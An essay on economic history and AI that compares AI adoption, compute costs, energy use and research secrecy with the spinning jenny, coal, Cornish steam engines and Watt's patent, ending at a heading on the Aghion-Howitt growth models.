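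They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. By one estimate they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Others reply that, unlike electricity, AI requires no new equipment for most users, and that a sufficiently capable AI system could do the work of adoption itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems would be able to join a company much as a new remote employee does, learning its procedures and using its existing software. Firms might therefore skip much of the slow work of building earlier, less capable AI into their operations. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) notes that information technology raised productivity sooner than steam had and that AI may be faster again, but he does not think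 this supports the most optimistic forecasts.

Consumer use strongly supports the claim that lack of equipment is not holding AI back. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 Sam Altman said that more than 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, were using it every week. Electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes 17 years after Edison began selling power. But trying a chatbot is much easier than wiring a house, and weekly users include people who ask a single question.

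Firms have moved more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) report answers to a US Census Bureau question about firms' use of AI, which show the share using it rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. The share would reach half in a little under five years if it kept rising by four points every eight months, or in less than three years if it kept growing by the same proportion. Factory electrification took about ten years to go from 25% to 53%. The measures are not equivalent, since a firm can count as an AI user while giving AI very little of its work.

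Large companies have adopted agents faster, but with little visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of gap, but profit is a poor measure of output. If competing firms all use AI to cut costs, they may have to pass the savings on to customers. Output could then rise while profits stay the same. The flat share also does not show whether the 37% were gaining more than before.

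Software is a better test, because it needs no new factories and programmers adopted AI early. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Much faster coding could have such a modest result because coding is only part of the work needed for a release. Suppose it takes 36% of that work, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, checking it and preparing it for users. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves the other stages unchanged, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.77 of its old level. The same staff can then produce 1.3 times as many releases, which matches the reported rise. This is only an illustration, because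 the 36% was chosen to match that rise using the highest estimate for coding. Some of the extra code may also just be longer code, in which case coding became less than 2.8 times as fast.

Slow organisations are a less plausible explanation for the lack of extra downloads, because the software had already been released. The additional programs may have been less useful, or users may have had no time to try more of them. Either way, if AI also took over checking and release, there would be even more programs, but people might not get much more of what they wanted.

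Overall, the 2026 evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how quickly AI use turns into results. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, because most firms have used AI to help employees do existing jobs, and few have let it run a whole process. A fair test of his argument would compare the output of similar firms that did and did not give AI responsibility for reorganising their work.

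New firms may provide that test sooner than old ones. Devine notes that electricity companies had more success with manufacturers building new plants than with those that already generated their own power, because a new plant could have separate motors from the start. A new firm could likewise design its work around AI without having to replace old procedures, but it would still have to win customers. If such firms started with 1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every two years, they would take about eleven years to reach half. They could grow faster in software or advertising, where customers can switch easily, than in hospitals or schools.

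## Did coal and high wages matter more than knowledge?

A firm that knows about a new machine may not buy it if it costs more than the labour it saves. Robert Allen thinks this explains why the Industrial Revolution was British. Labour in eighteenth-century Britain was expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines and to burn coal to run them. The same machines would have lost money in France or India, so inventors there had little reason to develop them. If he is right, cheaper research alone would not have done much to industrialize France or India.

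### What a spinning jenny saved

*The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007) tests this argument on James Hargreaves's spinning jenny. A spinning wheel turned one spindle, while a small jenny let one woman work 24. Hargreaves was an illiterate weaver, and his first backer was a small farmer and cloth merchant. Allen doubts that the jenny cost more than £500 to develop.

To find out whether a woman spinning at home should have bought one, he looks for the rate of return, r, at which ten years of savings are worth exactly the price of the machine:

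J = sum over ten years of (w × ΔL − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t

J is the jenny's price, w is a spinner's daily wage, ΔL is the days of work the jenny saves each year, m is the yearly maintenance cost, and t is the year. In Allen's central case, a woman spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples her speed, so she can make the same amount of yarn in 33 days and save 67.

An English jenny cost 840 pence, and a spinner earned 6¼ pence a day. The jenny saved 417 pence a year in labour and cost 84 pence a year to maintain, so it paid for itself in about two and a half years and returned 38% a year. In France a jenny cost 2,800 sous, and a spinner earned 9 sous a day. The jenny saved 600 sous a year and cost 280 to maintain, so it took almost nine of its ten years to pay for itself and returned only 2.5% a year. Other investments at the time yielded about 15%. For India, where Allen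 had to estimate the price of a jenny, the return was −5.2%.

Adoption of the spinning jenny largely fit these figures. Britain had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories. Per pound of raw cotton imported, Britain had about fourteen times as many jennies as France. French officials knew about the machine. John Holker, an English exile who worked for the French government, sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get one, and the government promoted copies of it.

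The jenny did badly in France both because wages were low and because the machine cost more there. At the exchange rate of the time, 6¼ pence was worth 12½ sous, so a French jenny cost about two thirds more than an English one. The table uses Allen's inputs to separate the two effects.

| | English price for a jenny | French price for a jenny |
|---|---|---|
| English wage | 38% | 15% |
| French wage | 22% | 2.5% |

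A spinning jenny would have been worth buying even at French wages if it had sold at the English price. This is consistent with Allen's argument, which concerns wages relative to the price of machines. But machines may have been expensive in France partly because it had fewer skilled mechanics, in which case a difference in skill caused some of the price gap. Allen's machine prices are also rough, because he found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them.

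Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) object to another of Allen's assumptions, that a woman who buys a jenny spins no more yarn than before and works far fewer hours. If she kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn at the old rate, the French return would be about 54%, and the jenny would have been profitable in both countries. That estimate is too high, because merchants would have paid less for yarn once many women were producing three times as much. The true return in France was probably between Allen's figure and 54%, so obstacles other than wages may have limited the jenny's adoption there.

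### Were English wages really high?

The economic historian Jane Humphries argued in 2013 that Allen's picture of a high-wage economy relied too much on men's pay. She thinks inventors and factory owners were responding to a supply of cheap labour from women and children. Allen replied in 2015 that women and children had shared in the high wages, and that a rise in women's pay around 1750 had made spinning machines much more profitable. In 2019 Humphries and Benjamin Schneider published records of spinners' pay from the late sixteenth century onwards. They found that pay was low and rose little before the spinning jenny appeared. Allen disputed these findings too.

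The records are hard to interpret because merchants paid spinners for the amount they spun, and many women spun only part of the day. Contemporary reports of weekly earnings range from two to five shillings, and Allen treats the lower figures as part-time work. If he is wrong, and women earning two shillings worked six full days, they made only 4 pence a day. At that wage, with his other inputs unchanged, the English return on the jenny falls to about 17%, barely better than the alternatives. The jenny stops being worthwhile below about 3.8 pence a day.

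Judy Stephenson challenged the evidence on builders, whose pay Allen uses to compare wages across countries and centuries. Much of that evidence consists of bills from London contractors. In 2018 she argued that contractors kept part of what they charged, so workers received 20 to 30% less than historians had thought. Allen disputed this correction as well. Even if estimates of spinners' pay also had to be cut by a quarter, the English return on a jenny would be about 24%. The comparison with France would change less if French building accounts contained the same error.

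Kelly and colleagues found that textile manufacturing grew in English counties with low wages, which is another difficulty for Allen's theory. Allen could answer that high national wages gave inventors a reason to develop machines, and that manufacturers then looked for the cheapest places to run them. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both high and low wages could then favour industry.

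### Coal and the limits of land

The historian E. A. Wrigley gives cheap coal a larger role. He argues that before coal, almost all energy came from plants, and therefore from land. People and horses needed food, and ironmasters needed wood for charcoal. Making 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. Such an economy could not grow for long, because farms and forests competed for the same land.

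Coal removed this limit because a mine takes up little land. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal England produced in 1800 would have required 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country. The table shows his estimates of energy use in England and Wales. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), a study of English growth, also uses these estimates.

| Year | Coal (petajoules) | All other sources (petajoules) | Coal's share |
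|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

By Wrigley's conversion, the coal used in 1850 was equivalent to about 45 million acres of woodland, well above England's total area of 32 million. But coal already supplied half the country's energy in 1700, when growth was still slow. It provided heat, while people, animals, wind and water did nearly all the mechanical work. Engineers had to invent the steam engine before coal could drive machines.

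In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021), Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's importance by comparing the growth of European cities between 1300 and 1900. Their data covered 2,180 cities, according to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but much faster afterward. Because people might have looked harder for coal near large cities, they also predicted its location from Carboniferous rocks, which formed long before there were cities.

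In a 2014 version of the paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke calculated that coal-using technology explained around 60% of the growth in city populations between 1750 and 1900. This is strong evidence that coal affected where industry grew, but weaker evidence about its effect on total growth, because some people who moved to coalfield cities would otherwise have lived and worked in other cities. Population is also an imperfect measure of output.

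Mokyr doubts that coal was essential. The Netherlands could import coal by sea and also had peat and wind, so he thinks a lack of coal does not explain why it industrialized later than Belgium. Coal cost at least twice as much in Ireland as in Britain, but outside metalworking, fuel made up at most 4% of an Irish manufacturer's costs. Ireland's low wages should have more than compensated. Gregory Clark and David Jacks estimated that importing Baltic timber instead of burning coal would have cost Britain at most 4% of national income, even in the 1860s.

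The timber estimate uses the share-times-saving rule, which works well for small changes but is much less reliable for replacing 92% of a country's energy, because the price of timber would have risen as Britain bought more of it. Clark and Jacks accept that Baltic forests would have been under strain by the 1860s. Their argument is more persuasive for the early cotton industry, which used little coal before 1830.

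### When did productivity begin to grow?

Wages alone are a poor guide to early productivity because they also depended on how many people shared the land. The Black Death of 1348 killed about a third of the English population, and wages rose because each surviving worker had more land. Bouscasse and colleagues separate this effect from better techniques. In the simplest version of their model,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log number of workers

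where α measures how much wages fall as the number of workers grows. They estimate α from the change in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s, on the assumption that the plague caused nearly all of it. This gives a value of 0.70, so 10% more workers would lower wages by about 6%. If the population grew by 10% and wages did not fall, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

By this method, productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. Wages and population changed greatly over those centuries, but in the 1630s both were almost exactly at their levels from around 1300. After that, the population grew without the fall in wages that population growth would previously have caused. Productivity growth most likely began in 1600, though in the simplest version of the model the probability that it began before 1640 is only 60%.

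Bouscasse and colleagues then add capital to the model and allow the importance of land to change after 1760. The table shows how each step changes their estimates of productivity growth per decade.

| Version of the model | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 3% | 16% |
| With capital and a changing role for land | 2% | 5% |

The change in the last row comes from data on rents. After 1760 the population and the stock of capital grew very quickly, which should have made land scarce and raised rents sharply, but rents rose only modestly. The model explains this by a fall in land's importance. A 10% increase in land would have raised output by about 5% before 1760, but by less than 3% by 1860. More than two thirds of the fast growth that the second version attributes to productivity therefore came from the declining role of land.

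Five other sets of wage data give similar results, so these findings do not depend on who is right in the dispute over wages. The assumption that land's importance stayed constant until the 1760s is more questionable. Coal's share of energy rose from 11% to 50% between 1560 and 1700, so some of the early productivity growth estimated with the model may have been coal replacing firewood.

### Do these explanations compete with Mokyr's?

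The date of 1600 is early for Mokyr's account, more than a century before theory and practice began to reinforce each other in Koschnick's data. But growth of 2% a decade is very slow, and productivity would take about 350 years to double at that rate. Trade, better farming or printing could have produced such growth without science, and earlier societies had grown as fast before they stalled. The seventeenth-century evidence doesn't contradict Mokyr's main claim that useful knowledge kept growth from dying out.

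Land became less important largely because engineers learned to turn coal into motion, so its decline does not show that knowledge mattered less. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to call this productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. Their results show that some inventions matter more than others. In one version of their model, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land remained as important as it was before industrialization, but 19-fold if land were only as important as it was by 1860.

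Allen's account conflicts with Mokyr's more directly. Allen argues that a different culture would not have made the spinning jenny profitable in France or India. Mokyr regards prices as a "steering mechanism" that influences what people invent but does not make them inventive. The jenny fits Allen's view better, because it needed little knowledge and its use depended on costs. The high-pressure steam engine fits Mokyr's better, because it spread to mills only as engineers learned more about it.

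### Cheap computing and dear labour

If Allen is right, AI will replace people first where they are expensive compared with computing. Suppose an AI system costs $6,000 a year per employee and saves a fifth of each employee's time. Buying it saves money wherever the job costs an employer more than $30,000 a year. An employer in a poorer country who pays $10,000 for the same job would lose money on it, but would break even if the price fell to $2,000. AI prices have been falling fast, so gaps in adoption between countries could close much sooner than they did for spinning machines.

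Wages also influence what developers build. OpenAI can justify spending $600 a day on coding agents for a researcher because a researcher's time is very valuable. Few employers would pay that much to help a cleaner or a shop assistant, so developers have less reason to build tools for those jobs, even if the technical problems are no harder.

Cheaper research would help only if it changed users' costs. If developing the jenny had been free, its backers would have saved up to £500, but an Indian spinner who bought one would still have lost money. If researchers had found a design that halved the price of a French jenny and its maintenance, however, the return would have risen from 2.5% to about 31%. AI research could overcome unfavourable prices in the same way if it makes machines cheaper as well as inventing new ones.

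### Power, chips and buildings

The energy account is less encouraging for AI, because AI is a new use of energy, whereas coal gave Britain a new supply. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use about 8 terawatt-hours.

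These amounts are small compared with world supply, but rapid growth could soon make them large. Suppose AI uses 0.5% of the world's electricity, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and each calculation needs 30% less electricity every year. AI's electricity use would then grow about 2.3-fold a year and reach a third of today's world supply in five years. Utilities could not build power stations that quickly, so computing would have to grow more slowly or chips would have to become efficient much faster. The 0.5% is an assumption, but if the true share were half as large, AI would reach a third of today's supply less than a year later.

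Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, warn that AI could repeat a fall in output per unit of energy that occurred in Britain. As coal and steam spread, output per kilowatt-hour in England and Wales fell from about $0.21 to $0.11. The authors attribute this to people adopting steam engines before understanding them well, and think AI is at a similar stage. The comparison may be right about waste, but the fall did not hold back British growth, because coal was abundant. An equally wasteful technology would be a much greater problem for a country short of electricity.

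Companies have so far found money more easily than power. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about 0.6% of world output. Chip supply has also grown quickly. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter.

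Investment cannot grow by 77% a year for long. After four more years at that rate, the same companies would be spending about $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of current world investment. To justify that spending, they would need far more revenue than AI companies now earn. On this account, the pace of growth depends heavily on how soon AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion, and on whether builders can get land, permits and grid connections.

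### Could AI do to labour what coal did to land?

According to the substitution argument, AI could let output grow without more workers, as coal let it grow without more land. A simple model shows how far the replacement would have to go. Suppose the number of workers is constant and firms add capital, including AI, as fast as output grows. Then

growth of output = growth of productivity ÷ labour's share of income

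With productivity growing by 1% a year, the results are as follows.

| Labour's share of income | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| 60% (roughly the present share in rich countries) | 1.7% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 33% |

Britain roughly halved its dependence on land in a century. Halving dependence on labour would double growth in this model, but explosive growth would require reducing it to almost nothing. The table leaves out the extra growth that would occur while AI took over the work, and with faster productivity growth, dependence on labour would not have to fall as far. But labour has many more uses than land had, so replacing nearly all of it is much harder.

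Coal could free the economy from land because producing it required little land. It did require a lot of labour, and Economics Observatory notes that more than 7% of working-age men worked in coal mining in 1900. AI could free the economy from labour only if producing AI required little labour. Economists should test this by measuring how much of the money spent on AI ends up as wages anywhere in its supply chain.

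The AI company's own payroll would understate labour's share of its revenue. Suppose a company charges $100 for a service, pays $15 in wages, keeps $5 as profit and spends $80 on chips, electricity and buildings. If half of that $80 eventually goes to workers at its suppliers and their suppliers, labour's share is 55%, close to that of an ordinary industry. That share would fall much only if AI and robots took over work in chip factories, power stations and construction.

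Profits could distort the result. If a chip shortage raised the price of the same service to $150, labour's share would fall from 55% to 37%, even though the service took as many hours of work as before. A better measure would be the hours of work needed for a given amount of computing, though this would still describe only the present supply chain. A low figure would show that AI could expand without many more workers, but not that it could do people's jobs in hospitals and schools or on building sites.

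The British evidence suggests that pay is also worth watching. Because rents barely rose while everything used alongside land multiplied, Bouscasse and colleagues inferred that land had become less important. The equivalent sign for labour today would be wages that barely rose while output and the stock of computers grew very fast. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, but a large fall would be surprising while AI revenue is still around a tenth of a percent of world output.

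## Does knowledge have to be open to drive growth?

Discoveries by AI can raise output widely only if people outside the company that owns the AI can use them. Mokyr considers access to knowledge as important as discovery, but eighteenth-century Europe was only partly open. Natural philosophers, as scientists were then called, gave their findings away in letters and print. They earned credit by publishing first, and a good reputation could bring a salaried post or a patron. Makers lived by selling things, so many kept their methods secret or took out patents. Nuvolari's *Open source software development* cites the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who see this difference in rewards as the fundamental distinction between science and technology.

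Unlike secrecy, a patent lets other people learn a method, though it stops them from using it. By the late eighteenth century, English patentees had to describe their inventions in writing. Any engineer could therefore study Watt's separate condenser, but until 1800 nobody could lawfully build one without his permission.

### Rivals who shared their methods

Robert Allen, who calculated the returns on the spinning jenny, also found that competing firms shared what they learned in the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between about 1850 and 1875. He called this *collective invention*. A firm that built a new blast furnace told its competitors how the furnace was designed and how well it worked, often through engineering societies and journals. If a taller furnace proved cheaper to run, the next firm built one slightly taller. Over the period, firms saved fuel by raising the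 usual furnace height from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more and the temperature of the air blast from about 600°F to 1,400°F.

Cornwall's engineers did something similar with steam engines. The county's copper and tin mines needed engines to pump out water, and their coal came by sea from Wales, so fuel was a large expense. In 1811 a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication edited by the mine manager Joel Lean that described the design, operation and performance of the county's engines. A year later Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that became the standard Cornish design, and he did not patent it.

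Engineers measured an engine's performance by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. The table uses figures from Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*.

| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engine with Smeaton's improvements, 1770s | 7–10 |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 |
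| Average Cornish engine, 1821 | 28 |
| Average Cornish engine, 1844 | over 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | over 100 |

The average rose by about 2.5% a year after 1821. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines, thought the improvements had been so gradual that it was difficult to say who had made them. Few were patented. Nuvolari counts 12 Cornish patents among the 128 that British steam engineers took out before 1813, but only 9 among the 1,007 from 1813 to 1852. When Arthur Woolf offered the mines his patented engine in return for a share of the fuel savings, most waited until the patent expired in 1818.

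We cannot attribute all of this progress to the *Reporter*, which appeared at almost the same time as Trevithick's engine. Copper mining was also expanding, so engineers could try out changes in the many new engines the mines were installing.

Sharing also suited Cornwall's circumstances. Engineers had no adequate theory of the steam engine, so they learned most by comparing many engines. They worked as consultants for different mines, and good published results brought them more work. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained from better engines anywhere in the district. Similarly, many ironmasters in Cleveland owned local ore, which became more valuable as furnaces improved.

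Bessen and Nuvolari explain in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* why sharing did not destroy profits. Suppose that copper costs £100 a ton to produce by old methods and £70 with better engines. As long as the market still needs copper from mines using the old methods, the price stays near £100, and every improved mine earns about £30 a ton even if all of them use the same methods. Once the improved mines can supply the whole market, competition pushes the price towards £70, and a firm that tells its rivals about a new improvement gives away its advantage.

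The mines' accounts are consistent with this explanation. Dolcoath, which reported on its engines more often than the other mines in a small sample, paid its investors about £20 in dividends for every £1 they put in. But Cook's Kitchen, which also reported often, returned only £0.16 for every £1. A mine could therefore share information about its engines and still make large profits, but sharing did not guarantee them.

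American steelmakers shared knowledge within a closed group. From the 1860s, firms using the Bessemer process licensed its patents from a common pool, and their engineers exchanged what they learned. The price of steel rails, less the cost of the pig iron in them, fell by 78% between 1867 and 1877. Most of this free exchange ended once the new process dominated the market, as Bessen and Nuvolari's explanation would predict.

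Even when engineers published their results, others did not always believe them. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how, in 1838, the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated, although the best engines had already passed his limit by 1821. The theory was wrong, and it made knowledge that anyone could read harder to use. Open data also did not keep progress going indefinitely, and Cornish engineers met diminishing returns after about 1846.

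### Did Watt's patent hold back steam?

Cornish mine owners had disliked patents since their dealings with Boulton and Watt. Parliament had extended Watt's 1769 patent to 1800, and the partners charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. If the old engine had a duty (work done per bushel of coal) of 10 million and the new one 26 million, coal use fell by about 62%. The mine kept two thirds of that saving, so its total bill for coal and royalties fell by 41%.

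These terms left mines with a good reason to buy, and the partners built 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. The stronger objection to the patent is that it obstructed other inventors. Jonathan Hornblower developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but Nuvolari reports that Boulton and Watt refused to license their invention and prevented him from perfecting his own.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that such tactics held back steam technology as a whole. Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay* quotes their claim that few steam engines were built under Watt's patent and that competitors seem to have saved their inventions until it expired. Selgin and Turner's *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) reports that Boldrin and Levine originally estimated the delay to the Industrial Revolution at up to two decades.

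In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, Selgin and Turner (2011) reply that high-pressure steam came late mainly for reasons other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. They suggest the patent may even have hastened it, because Trevithick wanted an engine that did not infringe Watt's rights. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they also argue that the law did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt could protect only his condenser. Nuvolari thinks the patent was much broader.

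The two sides also disagree about how the partners behaved. Bottomley (2021) uses new archival evidence in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* to argue that they were reluctant to go to court and were ultimately willing to license the condenser. This is hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's account, unless the partners treated Hornblower differently from others or changed their policy.

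Comparisons of progress before and after the patent expired do not settle the question. Open Source Initiative's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* says that duty rose by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852. These figures make sense only as percentages of the starting level, because a compound rate of 8.5% would have raised duty 22-fold in the second period, which is far too much. The equivalent compound rates are about 2.3% and 3.9%. The first period also includes thirteen years after the patent expired.

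Those years are a problem for Boldrin and Levine's argument. If the patent had been the main obstacle, Cornish engines should have improved soon after 1800. Instead, Nuvolari describes a period of "slackness" that lasted until 1811, during which mine owners enjoyed their freedom from royalties and neglected their engines. Progress resumed only when they had both a better design and a way to compare results.

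Crafts's estimates of steam's contribution to growth imply that if every stage of steam's development had come twenty years earlier, British output per worker would have been about 0.4% higher in 1800 and 8% higher in 1850. Any delay caused by Watt's patent would account for far less than the 8%, because that figure includes railways and better boilers, which depended on much more than the patent. The patent probably delayed some improvements to pumping engines, but the evidence does not support the claim that it delayed the Industrial Revolution by decades.

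Many inventors did not patent their inventions. The economic historian Petra Moser studied nearly 7,000 British and American exhibits at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, 89% of the British exhibits had no patent.

An unpatented invention was not necessarily open, however. The chemist Humphry Davy refused to patent his miners' safety lamp of 1815 because he wanted it to spread quickly, but other inventors relied on secrecy. Moser found that patenting varied greatly between industries and could increase when scientific advances made secrets harder to keep. Her data exclude methods that makers would not exhibit. Her evidence that invention could flourish without patents therefore does not show that it could flourish without secrecy.

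### How AI research became more secret

AI research was unusually open until about 2020. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and sources of training text. OpenAI withheld this information from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

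Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the size of the fall is uncertain because some of the questions and companies changed. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The Cornish example helps explain the change. Most customers choose between rival AI systems, so competition between AI companies sets the price, even where hiring a person to do the work would cost far more. A company that publishes a better method soon faces cheaper or better rivals. Firms that sell something alongside AI, such as chips, have more reason to share, because a good free model increases demand for their product, much as a better furnace raised the value of Cleveland's ore.

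OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 are only partly open. Mathematicians can check the theorems and build on them, but they cannot use the unreleased model that produced the proofs. Smeaton, by contrast, published his tables with a description of his apparatus, so another engineer could repeat the experiments or extend them to a new kind of wheel.

Some companies release *open-weight models*, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Users can run and adapt these models, but the company may still keep its training data and methods secret. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

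### How much could secrecy slow research?

A secret method can still raise output. Watt's engines pumped water for mines that had no right to copy them, and a business can use a closed AI model without knowing how it works. Secrecy hinders later improvements more, because other researchers cannot build on what they do not know and may spend months rediscovering it.

In Jones's equation, if research effort grows steadily but such duplication wastes half of it, technology eventually follows the same path as it would without the waste, but later. The delay is the time effort takes to double. That is about eight months if effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI, and about 18 years if it grows by 4% a year.

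Secrecy among AI companies might therefore delay progress in AI itself by less than a year. The delay could be much longer in a field such as battery chemistry, where research effort has grown slowly, if a company used AI to find better materials and told nobody how they worked. That delay would be shorter if other firms could use AI to rediscover the materials.

### Could one laboratory pull ahead in private?

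Secrecy could also speed up progress inside the company that keeps the secret. An AI laboratory might use its best model for its own research and release it late or never. Each improvement would help produce the next, but customers would still be using an older version, so the gains would have little effect on national output. A shortage of computing power would strengthen the temptation to hold the model back, because chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time.

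Boulton and Watt had a much longer lead but did not pull further ahead in this way. According to the free-market publisher FEE, the fuel efficiency of steam engines did not rise between 1786 and 1800. But the partners could not turn royalties into thousands of new engineers, whereas an AI company can buy more chips to run more copies of its model.

Industrial research laboratories are a more encouraging precedent for research inside companies. *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (Harvard's Growth Lab, 2026) describes an analysis of 1.6 million patents, which found that these laboratories helped bring about a surge of novel inventions in the early twentieth century. But the patents made the inventions public, so the analysis provides little evidence about what happens when a company keeps its results secret.

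A four-month lag can put the leader far ahead if progress is fast enough. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be if its rivals always stayed the same number of months behind. The last column assumes that the leader also uses each model privately for six months before releasing it.

| Time for the leader's efficiency to double | Four months ahead | Ten months ahead |
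|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | about 1,000 times |

The last row is an extreme case, and Cunningham and colleagues found that AI's feedback on research was still too weak to sustain such an acceleration. But the table shows why Epoch AI's estimate is only limited reassurance. The estimate compares released models, so it would not include a lead that exists only inside a laboratory.

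Such a lead is hard to keep, partly because researchers change jobs. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Employees who leave must still protect trade secrets, but they take with them a sense of which approaches worked and which failed.

Competitors can also learn from a finished product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step, but hid its full reasoning from users. Rivals could still see that the approach worked, so they knew what to try. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model, R1, and published its main training method. An open release like this also gives researchers at universities and small firms a model to build on, and it can make public what several other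 companies have kept secret.

These limits would weaken if AI did more of the research, because a laboratory with fewer human researchers would have fewer people who could take its ideas to a competitor. Rivals could not imitate an unreleased product unless they learned about it some other way, and they would need enough chips to use what they learned. Keeping a lead private would still be expensive, because the laboratory would have to keep buying chips. To fund this, it would have to release products that customers would pay for or persuade investors to wait for returns.

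### Secrecy for safety

Some knowledge is dangerous to publish. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. The developer can restrict access to a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Delaying the release of the weights by even a few months might give software companies time to fix the weaknesses before everyone has the model.

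Secrecy meant to prevent misuse also protects profits, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason matters more. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from finding faults the developer has missed. A company could avoid some of these problems by withholding instructions for dangerous uses while publishing its safety methods, test results and accident reports.

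In 1855 manufacturers in Manchester founded an association to collect reports on the safety and efficiency of their boilers, using *Lean's Engine Reporter* as a model. According to Nuvolari, every member could read the records, which identified each firm by number unless it agreed to be named. The association attracted only a small proportion of steam users. AI companies could report dangerous failures in the same way, but there are so few leading laboratories that readers might soon work out which company each number stood for.

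## What do the 2025 Nobel laureates and their growth models say about AI?

Secrecy and patents limit who can use a discovery, but they also let its owner earn back the cost of the research. Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Peter Howitt of Brown University built a theory of growth around this trade-off. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained technological progress requires. Aghion and Howitt shared the other half for their theory of *creative destruction*, the process in which new products and methods replace old ones and wipe out the profits of the firms that relied on them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had described this process in 1942.

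Mokyr asks what people must know for one invention to lead to another. Aghion and Howitt ask why a firm would pay to develop an invention when a later one will destroy the profits from it. A society could understand nature well and still give firms no reason to invest, or it could reward inventors when nobody knew enough to improve anything. In both accounts, people who lose from new technology may try to stop it.

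### How firms race to replace one another

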